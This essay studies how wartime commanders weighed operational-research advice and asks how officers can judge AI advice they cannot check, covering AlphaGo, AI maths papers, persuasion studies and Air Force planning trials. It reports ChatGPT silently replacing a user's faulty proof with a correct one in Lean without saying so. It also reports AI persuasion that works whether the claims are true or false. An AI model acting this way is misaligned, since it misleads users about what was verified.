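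Dyson was harsher in Web of Stories' *The people at Operations Research in Bomber Command*, an interview recorded in 1998, where he called Dickins "a very spineless character". He also said that Blackett never visited the section and that Bomber Command deliberately kept people like Blackett out. But Dyson was a junior analyst who had not yet read Blackett's work, and he is unlikely to have heard much of what Dickins told Harris in private.

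Dickins's section gave the Command unwelcome news in several papers. Early in 1943 it reported that part of the force was still missing the target and that even expert crews sometimes failed. It asked for changes to the bomb aimer's compartment and to how the Command chose and trained bomb aimers. Wakelam found that the report quickly reached Harris, who told his deputy, Sir Robert Saundby, to fix the technical problems.

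In February 1944 Dickins sent Saundby a study that called for new tactics against the night fighters. Harris agreed to it on 25 February, and the groups received their instructions on 22 March. Eight days later the bombers sent to Nuremberg flew a straight leg of about 250 miles that passed close to two German fighter beacons, with no diversionary raid. So even after Harris had accepted the advice and issued it as policy, his own headquarters could plan a raid that didn't follow it.

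These papers were all about how to bomb, and none questioned whether Bomber Command should be attacking cities. In *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, another part of the interview, Dyson said that the Command needed somebody to tell it that its basic strategy was wrong, and that Blackett would have done so. But Blackett had already attacked the case for city bombing in 1942, without effect. His naval past helped him with the admirals, but the Air Staff saw him as a man from the Admiralty who wanted their bombers. Tizard lost the same argument even though he had worked with the RAF since before the war.

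Dickins's timidity does not explain the escape hatches either. Dyson's friend Mike O'Loughlin, who shared his office, found that only about 12 per cent of the men in downed British bombers bailed out, against about 50 per cent in American bombers, which had larger hatches. Dyson attributed nearly all of the gap to the hatches. But the Americans bailed out in daylight, while a British crew surprised at night by a fighter underneath may have had only seconds. Even if the hatches accounted for only a quarter of the gap, larger ones would have saved about one in ten of the men aboard the lost bombers.

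O'Loughlin campaigned for larger hatches but did not get them before the war ended. Nobody had a reputation to protect by keeping the hatches small, as the gunners did with the turrets. Dyson blamed bureaucracy, which is plausible because Harris could change a bomber's route or load by an order, but a new hatch meant altering an aircraft in mass production, and the factories came under another ministry.

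### Rank and access

In the home commands the head of a section usually ranked with a wing commander, below the officers in charge of the air staff branches he advised. According to the RAF's official history, his title of Scientific Adviser and his right to see the commander-in-chief whenever he needed to partly made up for this. Scientists also tended to stay longer than the officers around them. Few officers stayed on a command's operations staff for more than a year, whereas Dickins advised Harris throughout Harris's time at Bomber Command.

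Fighter Command's operational research section did better work when it shared a building with the operations and intelligence staff. For a short time in 1943 it moved from the headquarters at Stanmore to Garston, near Watford. Away from those staff, the scientists soon produced work below their usual standard, and the section later rejoined the headquarters. It also did so much routine statistical work that it hired more people and lost some of its character as a research group. Bomber Command gave such work to a small subsection with punched-card machines.

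Other sections had access but came too late. The one at the RAF's Middle East headquarters reached full strength only after the Battle of El Alamein, when the most critical period of the desert campaign was over.

Good relations depended largely on the commander. Harris wrote that scientists who visited briefly could never be as useful as those who shared the life of the Command. In the United States, a new anti-submarine group worked directly for the staff of Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the Navy, but its standing was uncertain. HistoryNet quotes its leader, the physicist Philip Morse, as recalling that officers seemed unsure "whether to ask us or order us to do things".

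The scientists also needed allies outside the headquarters. In *David Edgerton*, an interview from The Santiago Boys, the historian says that Tizard used behind-the-scenes politics to make operational research a central part of the war effort, and that many of Tizard's colleagues met at the Athenaeum, a London club.

### Larnder's rules

Larnder's June 1943 paper on writing reports is largely a set of instructions for getting advice accepted. He wanted each report's summary to end with definite recommendations where possible. If the aim was to provoke action, the scientists were to estimate what the Command would gain from it. Paragraphs had to follow the military pattern, and the detailed mathematics was to go into appendices.

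After the scientist had consulted officers, the report went to the commander with comments from every branch it affected, so that he could read the objections beside the argument. Larnder thought that a scientist who had consulted the officers properly would receive little comment beyond agreement.

The scientists could be as blunt as they liked in a draft that only the Command would see. Larnder compared this freedom to that of a court jester, who could say things that would have been treason from anyone else. He called it a very great privilege, to be used on occasion and never abused.

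The rules made it hard for a commander to dismiss a report, because his own staff had already read and amended it. They also let the staff stop a report before it reached him. A branch that disliked a proposal could argue against it for weeks, and a scientist who wanted agreement might drop the disputed part. If Dyson is right that nobody seriously pressed the turret proposal on Harris, it may have been stopped this way.

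Some officers distrusted the scientists' reasoning. Donald Bennett, who had commanded the Pathfinder Force, wrote after the war that scientists tended to start with preconceived ideas and then set out to prove them. The complaint fits Cherwell, who had no figures for his claim about morale. It applies less to Blackett's search for more evidence on convoys, because he had the loss figures before he had the theory.

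### Advice that the commander wanted to hear

Cherwell's minute supported a policy that the Air Staff had already adopted, which largely explains why his untested forecast was better received than Williams's more careful one for the Bay of Biscay. Dickins's section was in a similar position before the invasion of Normandy.

The invasion planners wanted heavy bombers to destroy railway yards in France and Belgium, and Harris wanted to keep bombing German cities. On 31 December 1943 he told Saundby to prepare a paper on what the Command could do for the invasion and to emphasise, among other points, that heavy bombers were generally ineffective against small targets. In February the section supplied figures that helped him. The planners had calculated that a ton of bombs would destroy an acre of railway yard, so a 50-acre yard would need 50 tons, or 17 bombers at the 3 tons a sortie that Cherwell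 had assumed. The section allowed for crews who turned back or missed badly, and put the requirement at 110 sorties with Oboe, or well over 1,000 with the less accurate H2S.

The results do not support the idea that Dickins produced the numbers his chief needed, as someone who shared Dyson's opinion of him might suspect. The section later studied 11 yards that the Command attacked with Oboe in March and April 1944, and found that the Command had sent 1.72 times the weight of bombs originally estimated as necessary. Four of the 11 still needed further attacks by daylight bombers. If the original estimate was the section's own, it was too optimistic, and Harris had wanted a pessimistic one.

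The commanders above Harris overruled him and ordered the attacks. Seven of the 11 yards needed no further attacks, so he had been wrong to call railways "an entirely unprofitable target". The section's arithmetic had been reasonable, but it covered only what an attack would take, and the commanders had to decide whether the invasion was worth that.

Commanders also accepted advice to keep a dangerous tactic. In the summer of 1943, when U-boats stayed on the surface and shot back, Coastal Command could have switched to bombing from a safer height. Its operational research section compared the aircraft lost with the U-boats sunk and found that the exchange strongly favoured the British. According to Walton, the Command kept attacking at low level. Without the figures, an officer under pressure from his crews might well have chosen differently.

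### Did the scientists correct the officers?

Historians disagree about what the scientists contributed. In the preface to *Blackett's War*, Stephen Budiansky writes that the scientists "repeatedly demonstrated to disbelieving admirals and generals" how to double or triple the effectiveness of the campaign against the U-boats. In his account, they used data to challenge officers who relied on tradition and instinct.

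Plenty of evidence supports him. T. E. Easterfield, who worked for Blackett at Coastal Command, recalled a base commander greeting him with "Another of these scientists! What the hell can they find to do?" Easterfield, who was studying how to schedule maintenance, helped to produce a simple formula that, according to HistoryNet, doubled the hours each aircraft could fly in a month, and the whole Command quickly adopted it. An air marshal quoted by the Naval Submarine League wanted scientists to "stick to their lasts", meaning keep to their own trade.

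In *The heuristics of war*, the historian William Thomas (2007) argued that the armed services already had technically sophisticated ways of planning, and that the scientists studied these methods and did not try to replace them. He made the case again in *Negotiating Expertise*, an essay on CASTAC's blog about the anthropology of science. He quotes a 1953 lecture in which Blackett described operational research as slow, careful enquiry by people who had immersed themselves in the life of a headquarters, not "the bright scientist suddenly intervening and telling the experts what to do". Thomas points out that the experts here are the officers.

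By his account, the scientists spelled out the officers' reasons, tested the logic, and collected data to see which course made the most sense. Officers could generally judge whether the work improved their own thinking, so they did not need to follow every step.

Advice seems to have been easier to accept when it built on rules or ideas the services already had. The clearest example is Blackett's use of the Admiralty's own escort rule to argue for larger convoys. Coastal Command's officers already knew that surfaced U-boats were the best targets, and one of its groups had asked to repaint its aircraft. When Harris approved the new tactics in 1944, he noted that most of them had "already been in our minds". He might have been claiming credit, but some of the tactics had already been tried.

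Thomas's account is less able to explain the cases where officers judged badly. Joubert could follow the scientists' argument about aiming errors, yet he blamed the weapon and backed the 600-pound bomb. The staff who rejected Dyson's result about experience had the data to check it. From November 1943, every bomber crew's post-raid report used the Command's standard form, which gave the number of operations the captain had flown, and headquarters used these entries as evidence of experience.

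The disagreement is partly about who the doubters were. In Bomber Command, crews were the ones most afraid of collisions and most attached to weaving, and headquarters often asked the scientists to help persuade them. At the Admiralty, the doubters about larger convoys were senior officers. Budiansky's description fits the convoy dispute better than most of the others.

Wakelam has defended Harris against Dyson's description of him as "a typical example of a prescientific military man", citing the minutes in which Harris approved the scientists' reports. Wakelam's *Operational research in RAF Bomber Command, 1941-1945 (Britain)* (2006) concluded that Harris and his senior officers relied on scientific advice for many important decisions, and that Harris had an intellectual flexibility that historians seldom recognise. This is convincing about tactics, but on the choice between cities and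 other targets, Harris used scientific advice when it supported him.

### The advice that nobody retells

These stories are a small selection from a much larger body of work. Bomber Command's section numbered its papers in several series, and three of the series that Wakelam cites had reached 89, 197 and 197 by the end of 1944. If each began at one, the section had written nearly 500 papers in those three series, and popular histories retell perhaps half a dozen. Nobody appears to have taken a random sample of the rest and checked what happened to the advice.

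Larnder's paper describes one way the records became flattering. If an investigation found the best way to use some piece of equipment, and also that the Command had been using it badly, Larnder wanted other commands to hear only the first finding. He told his scientists to rewrite the report for outside readers so that nobody could work out the second. Reports also needed permission and a covering letter from the Air Staff before they could leave the Command, so a finding that the staff rejected was less likely to be sent out. Spoken advice often left no report.

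Most of the people who wrote the postwar histories of operational research had taken part in it. Blackett wrote about his own successes, Waddington wrote the history of Coastal Command's section, and Dickins signed the one on Bomber Command's. The commanders who paid tribute in the official history had generally used their sections a great deal. Harris wrote that fighting a modern war without one "would be unthinkable". Scientists who had failed to persuade anyone had less reason to publish. The turret and hatch proposals are well known mainly because Dyson became famous for other work and lived long enough to describe them.

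Writers then made these stories part of a larger one about how science won the war. INFORMS (2015) explains that wartime researchers described their work so vaguely, as the application of "scientific method", that writers could easily place it beside radar and the atomic bomb. Writers also tidied the details. In HistoryNet's account of the depth charge, the scientists recommend a setting of 25 feet, attacks on U-boats "instantly" become five times as deadly, and the Germans conclude that the Americans have a new explosive. Blackett told almost the same story about the British, but in Britain the change took about a year, and the Germans really were facing a new explosive.

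Some recommendations failed after the services adopted them. The low-level bombsight that Coastal Command's scientists first promoted did not work, and they forecast too many night sightings in the Bay. Neither error did much harm, because the crews could go back to aiming by eye and Dönitz's change of orders made up for the missing sightings.

Cherwell's forecast was far more expensive, though defenders of the bombing can argue that the Air Staff would have attacked the cities without it.

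Waters blames Cherwell for a second failure, the return to counting ships as convoy losses even when U-boats sank them after the escort had left. He says the Naval Staff vigorously opposed this. In an invented example, 1,000 ships sail in convoy, and U-boats sink 10 under escort and another 10 after the escort has gone. They sink 4 per cent of ships that sail alone. Counting all 20 as convoy losses makes sailing alone look twice as dangerous as sailing in convoy, while counting only the 10 sunk under escort makes it look four times as dangerous. Waters believes the misleading figures led the Admiralty to exclude ships that should have sailed in convoy, and that thousands of sailors drowned as a result.

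His account is openly hostile to Cherwell, and he did not know whether the key document survived. He also does not estimate how many ships sailed alone because of the figures rather than for other possible reasons, such as speed or a shortage of escorts. If he is right, this was the worst scientific advice the Navy followed in the war, and Cherwell got it accepted through his closeness to Churchill, which had also helped his minute on bombing.

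## Machine advice that experts did not expect, 2016 to 2026

Cherwell and Blackett owed some of their influence to their personal standing. Since 2016, experts have had to judge surprising advice from computer programs, which have no such standing. How well they can check it depends on the field. Anyone can see who won a game of Go, and a computer can check some mathematical proofs, but a military staff may not learn whether a war plan is good until someone carries it out.

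### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, played a Go match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. DeepMind said the program had estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

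The win is only weak evidence that the move was good, since AlphaGo might have won without it. Three days later, in the fourth game, Lee played an unexpected move. AlphaGo answered it badly, then played several moves that baffled the commentators, and lost. Some of AlphaGo's strange-looking moves were strong and others were weak, and nobody could have told which were which by how strange they looked. Go players could tell afterwards, by studying the positions and playing them out again as often as they liked.

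### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether top players could learn ideas from it. They published the final version in the journal *PNAS* in 2025 under nearly the same title.

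AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these numbers for patterns that went with a particular kind of plan, and called each pattern a concept. They kept a concept only if it contained something missing from human games and if another AI system could learn it from examples. They then used chess positions that illustrated each remaining concept as puzzles.

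Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, near the top of the world rankings. Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the preprint.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
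|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25 per cent) | 24 of 52 (46 per cent) |

If the players had learned nothing and all the puzzles were equally hard, chance would produce a gap this large only a few times in a hundred. But the researchers acknowledge that the new puzzles may have been easier. No control group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, so some of the gain may also have come from practice.

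In one puzzle a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a more aggressive square, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In one continuation, that weakness made a queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster had not thought of the idea, but after seeing the analysis he called it "clever" and explained why the pawn move mattered, much as an officer could follow Williams's argument about depth charges.

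The players did not always use the ideas they understood. In the last round, some of them mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else. Schut and colleagues suspect that they fell back on strategies they knew better.

The study shows that people can learn some of the concepts a superhuman program uses. It can't show what share of them people can learn, because the researchers had already thrown out every concept that another AI failed to learn.

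### Seven hundred mathematics papers

AI companies began claiming new mathematical results before outsiders could check them. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions he had missed. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians tested AI systems on ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. The Sociable reports that the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, and that experts judged two of them correct.

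On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by a model that the public could not use. They covered 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant. If each group answered one problem, OpenAI published answers to about one problem in eleven. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, mathematicians can't tell which kinds of problem the model gets wrong.

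Some of the manuscripts came with proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The share is uncertain. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites OpenAI's repository for a figure of 42 per cent of the main results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives about a third. The figures may measure different things or come from different dates, since OpenAI kept adding Lean proofs after the release.

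The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements, according to Retraction Watch. OpenAI credited its own audit with finding the wrong sign, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

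Those 17 manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the total, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because people found these faults within a day or so. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, and some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain serious errors. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

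Someone has to read the others to check them, and many are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University writes that a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked a public version of ChatGPT about one of the best-known results, and the reply described it as "a serious hallucination". The chatbot can be wrong too, so its answer is worth little until an expert confirms it.

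### What a Lean proof guarantees

A mathematician can rely on a theorem proved in Lean even if she cannot follow the proof. She has to check that the Lean statement of the theorem means what she thinks it means, and the computer checks the proof. This is the best method anyone has for trusting a conclusion without understanding the reasons for it.

Writing proofs in Lean took much less work in 2026. In May, Meta claimed to have put 26 textbooks into Lean, but the result was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's AI agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code, and experts accepted it. By November, Anthropic could do the same work in 30 hours. That month a startup, Axiom Math, announced a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages and had never been fully understood by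 any one person. According to Quanta Magazine, Axiom Math reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while doing this work.

The checked proof may not be the one that people read, however. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, began with a theorem from school algebra. If p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as

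(x − 1)(x + 1)²

At x = 0 this equals −1, but p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for this proof in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the proof, so a careless user could have concluded that his own argument was sound.

They then looked at a much harder case. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI had announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, together with a Lean version. The paper shows that a solution can break down in a finite time. One of its estimates bounds the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The Lean code uses m + 5, so it proves a weaker statement. The two versions also differ in an estimate of the fluid's pressure and in the argument for it.

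Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the conclusion holds, but mathematicians who read the paper to learn why it is true are studying an argument that nobody has fully checked.

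Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could translate every mathematical text into Lean without changing its meaning. Experts can still compare a single paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did with help from ChatGPT, which found the mismatch over derivatives in less than four minutes.

OpenAI has released some later results more cautiously. On 26 October it said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before it is published. A day earlier, an independent panel of mathematicians had advised AI companies not to choose in advance who sees their results. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the panel warned that this leads to biased selection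 and lets a company borrow the reviewers' reputation. Three computer scientists examining another October result wrote that taking part did not mean they certified it.

### Too little trust and too much

Most people who receive a machine's advice have nothing like Lean to check it with, so they go by its record and their own impressions. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people react to a forecasting program's mistakes. Some participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, some a person, some both and some neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person.

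A visible mistake is a poor reason to drop a good adviser, because even one that is right nine times in ten has about a 65 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in ten recommendations (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The better test is whether the alternative makes more mistakes.

People who have not seen a program fail may trust its advice more than a person's. In six experiments reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), ordinary people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters, including Americans working in national security, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

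Trusting machine advice too much can also lead to bad decisions. In *Automation Bias* (2012), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled trials of software that advises doctors and found that wrong advice made a wrong decision about 26 per cent more likely than no advice did.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a military setting, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the result is only weak evidence about officers, but it suggests that a short course on AI could make a military staff more likely to trust it too much.

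### An adviser that wins arguments

An adviser can also win people over by arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Volunteers in Britain rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. To measure persuasion, the researchers took the change in rating and subtracted the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

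| Persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. The researchers later gave 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at each point in their old conversations. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

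The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers held it to a debater's length and speed. It then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It normally sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. At full speed it made about 37 factual claims in each conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. Across all the groups, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people moved than the number of accurate claims.

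Listeners were also very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

This is why winning an argument is weaker evidence of being right when the winner is a very good persuader. Suppose a commander thinks a proposed plan is as likely to be sound as unsound. His staff officer can convince him of 80 per cent of sound plans and 30 per cent of unsound ones. If the officer convinces him, the chance that the plan is sound rises to

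0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30) ≈ 73 per cent

Now suppose that an AI can convince him of 95 per cent of sound plans and 85 per cent of unsound ones. If the AI convinces him, the chance is only

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53 per cent

The AI persuades the commander more often, but the commander learns almost nothing from this about whether the AI is right. The percentages are invented. Hackenburg and colleagues could not measure such rates because their topics were political opinions with no agreed right answer. But if true and false claims move listeners about equally, as they did in that study, an AI probably persuades people about as often when it is wrong as when it is right.

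The experiment's conditions differed from those in a headquarters, because the listeners were paid volunteers who talked to strangers online and had no staff, records or rival advisers to consult. The AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the topic (5.4 points against 7.0). When the researchers contacted people again, in most cases about ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that would not help a commander who has to decide this week.

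The AI changed what people did as well as what they said. In a separate test, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking with a professional fundraiser. An officer who prides himself on acting only on his own judgement may still act differently after a long exchange with such a system.

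### Trials of AI military planning

The US Air Force has tested AI on courses of action, which are proposed plans for a mission, including which aircraft to send and by what route. It planned three experiments for 2025 under the name DASH. Breaking Defense reported that in the first, a command staff with AI tools made decisions seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions.

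In the next experiment, two companies each used software to produce more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was as accurate as human staff. But Major General Robert Claude said that humans would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future" because some would not work (Breaking Defense, 2025).

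Checking the plans could take much longer than writing them. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 for each problem, and the software needed about three minutes to write them. One program's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, though a fix would have raised the figure above 90. At 70 per cent, 90 of the 300 plans would be faulty. An officer who spent one minute on each plan would need five hours to check all 300. In practice he would look at a few, and someone would have to decide which ones he saw.

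In the third experiment, the best AI systems wrote plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of these were "viable and tactically valid". Human staff took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the programme, said his team had seen no hallucinations (facts that an AI makes up). Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning software had made subtle errors.

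The 97 per cent is the score of the best AI systems and the 48 per cent that of human staff in general, so the gap between typical AI systems and typical staff was probably smaller. If staff plans were as weak in the second experiment as in the third, the software that was "on par" with them was not very good either.

None of these figures compares the plans by outcome. A plan is viable if the aircraft have enough fuel and time and the tactics make sense, but a viable plan can still lose. Comparing outcomes would mean carrying out both sets of plans in the same exercises or simulated battles, against opponents who fought back and did not know the source of each plan. Such a test would show which plans did better, though errors in the simulations could affect the result.

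Experienced officers who score plans for validity will tend to mark down a plan that breaks the rules they were taught, whether the plan is a mistake or an improvement. Most professional Go players would probably have called AlphaGo's move 37 an error if asked to grade it before seeing the rest of the game.

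## What the wartime cases say about AI plans that commanders cannot check

In *Studies of War*, Blackett (1962) wrote that his approach to military problems came largely from the detailed studies his groups had made during the war. With nuclear weapons in mind, he also thought it both vital and difficult to work out how far the lessons of earlier wars still applied. Writers on military AI face the same difficulty, and most have looked for lessons outside operational research.

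### Which precedent?

The closest comparison is by David Alderson, head of the operations research department at the US Naval Postgraduate School. In *The Future of Operations Analysis in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Alderson (2026) starts from Blackett and from Morse and Kimball, then asks how much of the analyst's work AI can do. He compares mathematical optimisation, in which analysts write a problem as equations and a computer searches for the best answer, with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. An optimisation program can prove that no better solution exists, or that the problem has no solution. A language model gives no such guarantee and will probably produce a plausible answer even when the problem has no solution.

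Alderson does not expect even expert users to notice when the advice is wrong. He cites a study in which about 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses reviewed old intensive-care cases. Compared with working without AI, they did 53 to 67 per cent better when its predictions were most accurate and 96 to 120 per cent worse when its predictions were most misleading.

His contrast between the two methods is too sharp, because a language model can write the equations and pass them to an optimisation program. The program's proof would also apply only to the problem as written. A computer would have confirmed that Cherwell multiplied correctly, but it could not have confirmed what he assumed about morale.

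Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, trace military AI back to rules of thumb such as the "Tizzy angle", which Tizard worked out for steering fighters. A controller drew a line on the map from the fighter to the bomber and measured the angle between that line and the bomber's course. He sent the fighter off at the same angle to the line, on the same side. If both aircraft flew at the same speed, their courses formed the equal sides of a triangle and they met at its tip. With this rule the RAF intercepted about 90 per cent of bombers whose height it knew. Any controller could check the geometry with a protractor, but nobody can check a modern neural network that way.

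Other writers use different precedents. Cortes (2026), in *The Strategy of the Boffins*, uses Tizard's committee to argue for involving scientists in strategy and tactics as well as equipment. Daniels, in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, draws on the aircraft carrier. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, warns against reducing war to mathematical estimates, citing the counting of enemy dead under Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense during much of the Vietnam War.

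The fullest case for acting on plans that commanders cannot understand uses an example from the American Civil War. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) recall that in 1863 General Grant proposed to leave his supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate Sherman expected disaster but obeyed, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to produce plans that look as wrong to commanders as Grant's did to Sherman, and they want the US military to learn to carry them out.

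But Sherman understood the plan well enough to make a specific objection, that an army without supplies might be trapped. Grant's plan was surprising, like the advice to sail larger convoys, but it was not opaque. People also remember Vicksburg because the plan worked, so it is weak evidence of how often such gambles succeed.

Six weeks earlier the same magazine had published the opposite view in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (Lindelauf and Meerveld, 2025). Pfaff (2026), in the foreword to the US Army War College study *Fighting with Data*, also favours systems that expose uncertainty and encourage questions over ones that replace military judgement "with faster computation".

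### The argument for trust

The argument that draws on the wartime scientists has to be pieced together, but its steps are plain enough.

1. During the war, scientists' surprising advice proved better than the judgement of experienced officers.
2. Delay in following the advice cost lives.
3. A superhuman AI will also give advice that surprises officers.
4. So commanders should act on the AI's advice even when they do not understand it.

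Counterintuitive wartime advice proved right about larger convoys and shallower depth charges. These successes are much weaker evidence about scientific advice in general, because popular histories retell only a handful of cases out of hundreds. Cherwell's forecast should also be counted among the cases.

Gerras and Hill (2025), both of the US Army War College, offer some independent support for doubting officers' intuition. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that experts develop reliable intuition only in a stable setting, with repeated practice and prompt feedback. War rarely provides any of these. Coastal Command's crews, for example, rarely got to attack a U-boat and overestimated their own aim.

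Gerras and Hill think that AI can learn where people cannot, partly because it survives its mistakes. But an AI also needs feedback, and if war provides little, most of the AI's experience must come from simulations. In that case, nobody knows how often its advice would be right in a real campaign.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI and a commander's staff each make the same 100 decisions between two options. The AI is known to be right 95 times and the staff 80 times, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the AI is right in about 19 decisions, and only the staff are right in about 4, so when they disagree the AI is right about 83 per cent of the time. The commander should still follow the AI in those cases if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. But the AI is wrong more than three times as often when it contradicts the staff as it is overall, so he would be wrong to assume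 that any one surprising plan has a 95 per cent chance of being right.

A superhuman AI will probably surprise people. Hill and Blair also argue that the more creative a plan is, the less a commander will understand it, but the wartime record does not fit that argument well. Sailing larger convoys was among the most counterintuitive recommendations of the war, yet Blackett explained it in three steps. A superhuman planner may find ideas that no person could follow, but some of its best ones may be simple once someone points them out.

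### What delay costs

People die when commanders refuse good advice or take too long to accept it. Adopting larger convoys earlier would have saved perhaps 30 or 40 ships in six months, or more than one a week. If Blackett's group took eight weeks to gather its evidence and win the argument, the time spent checking the advice led to the loss of about ten ships.

U-boats were sinking about 20 ships a month in the main North Atlantic convoys. If the advice had been wrong and had doubled those losses for two months before the Admiralty noticed, another 40 or so ships would have been sunk. Losing ten ships in order to check the advice first made sense only if it had more than about a one in four chance of being wrong and the checks would have caught the error. With an adviser as good as Blackett, an admiral could reasonably have ordered larger convoys at once and watched the results.

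The same calculation gives a different answer for a plan that risks the whole merchant fleet. If a mistake would lose 500 ships and the delay for checking would still lose ten, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2 per cent. Advice that risks little and can be reversed needs less scrutiny than a campaign plan. Commanders in the war roughly followed this rule, except in the bombing of cities.

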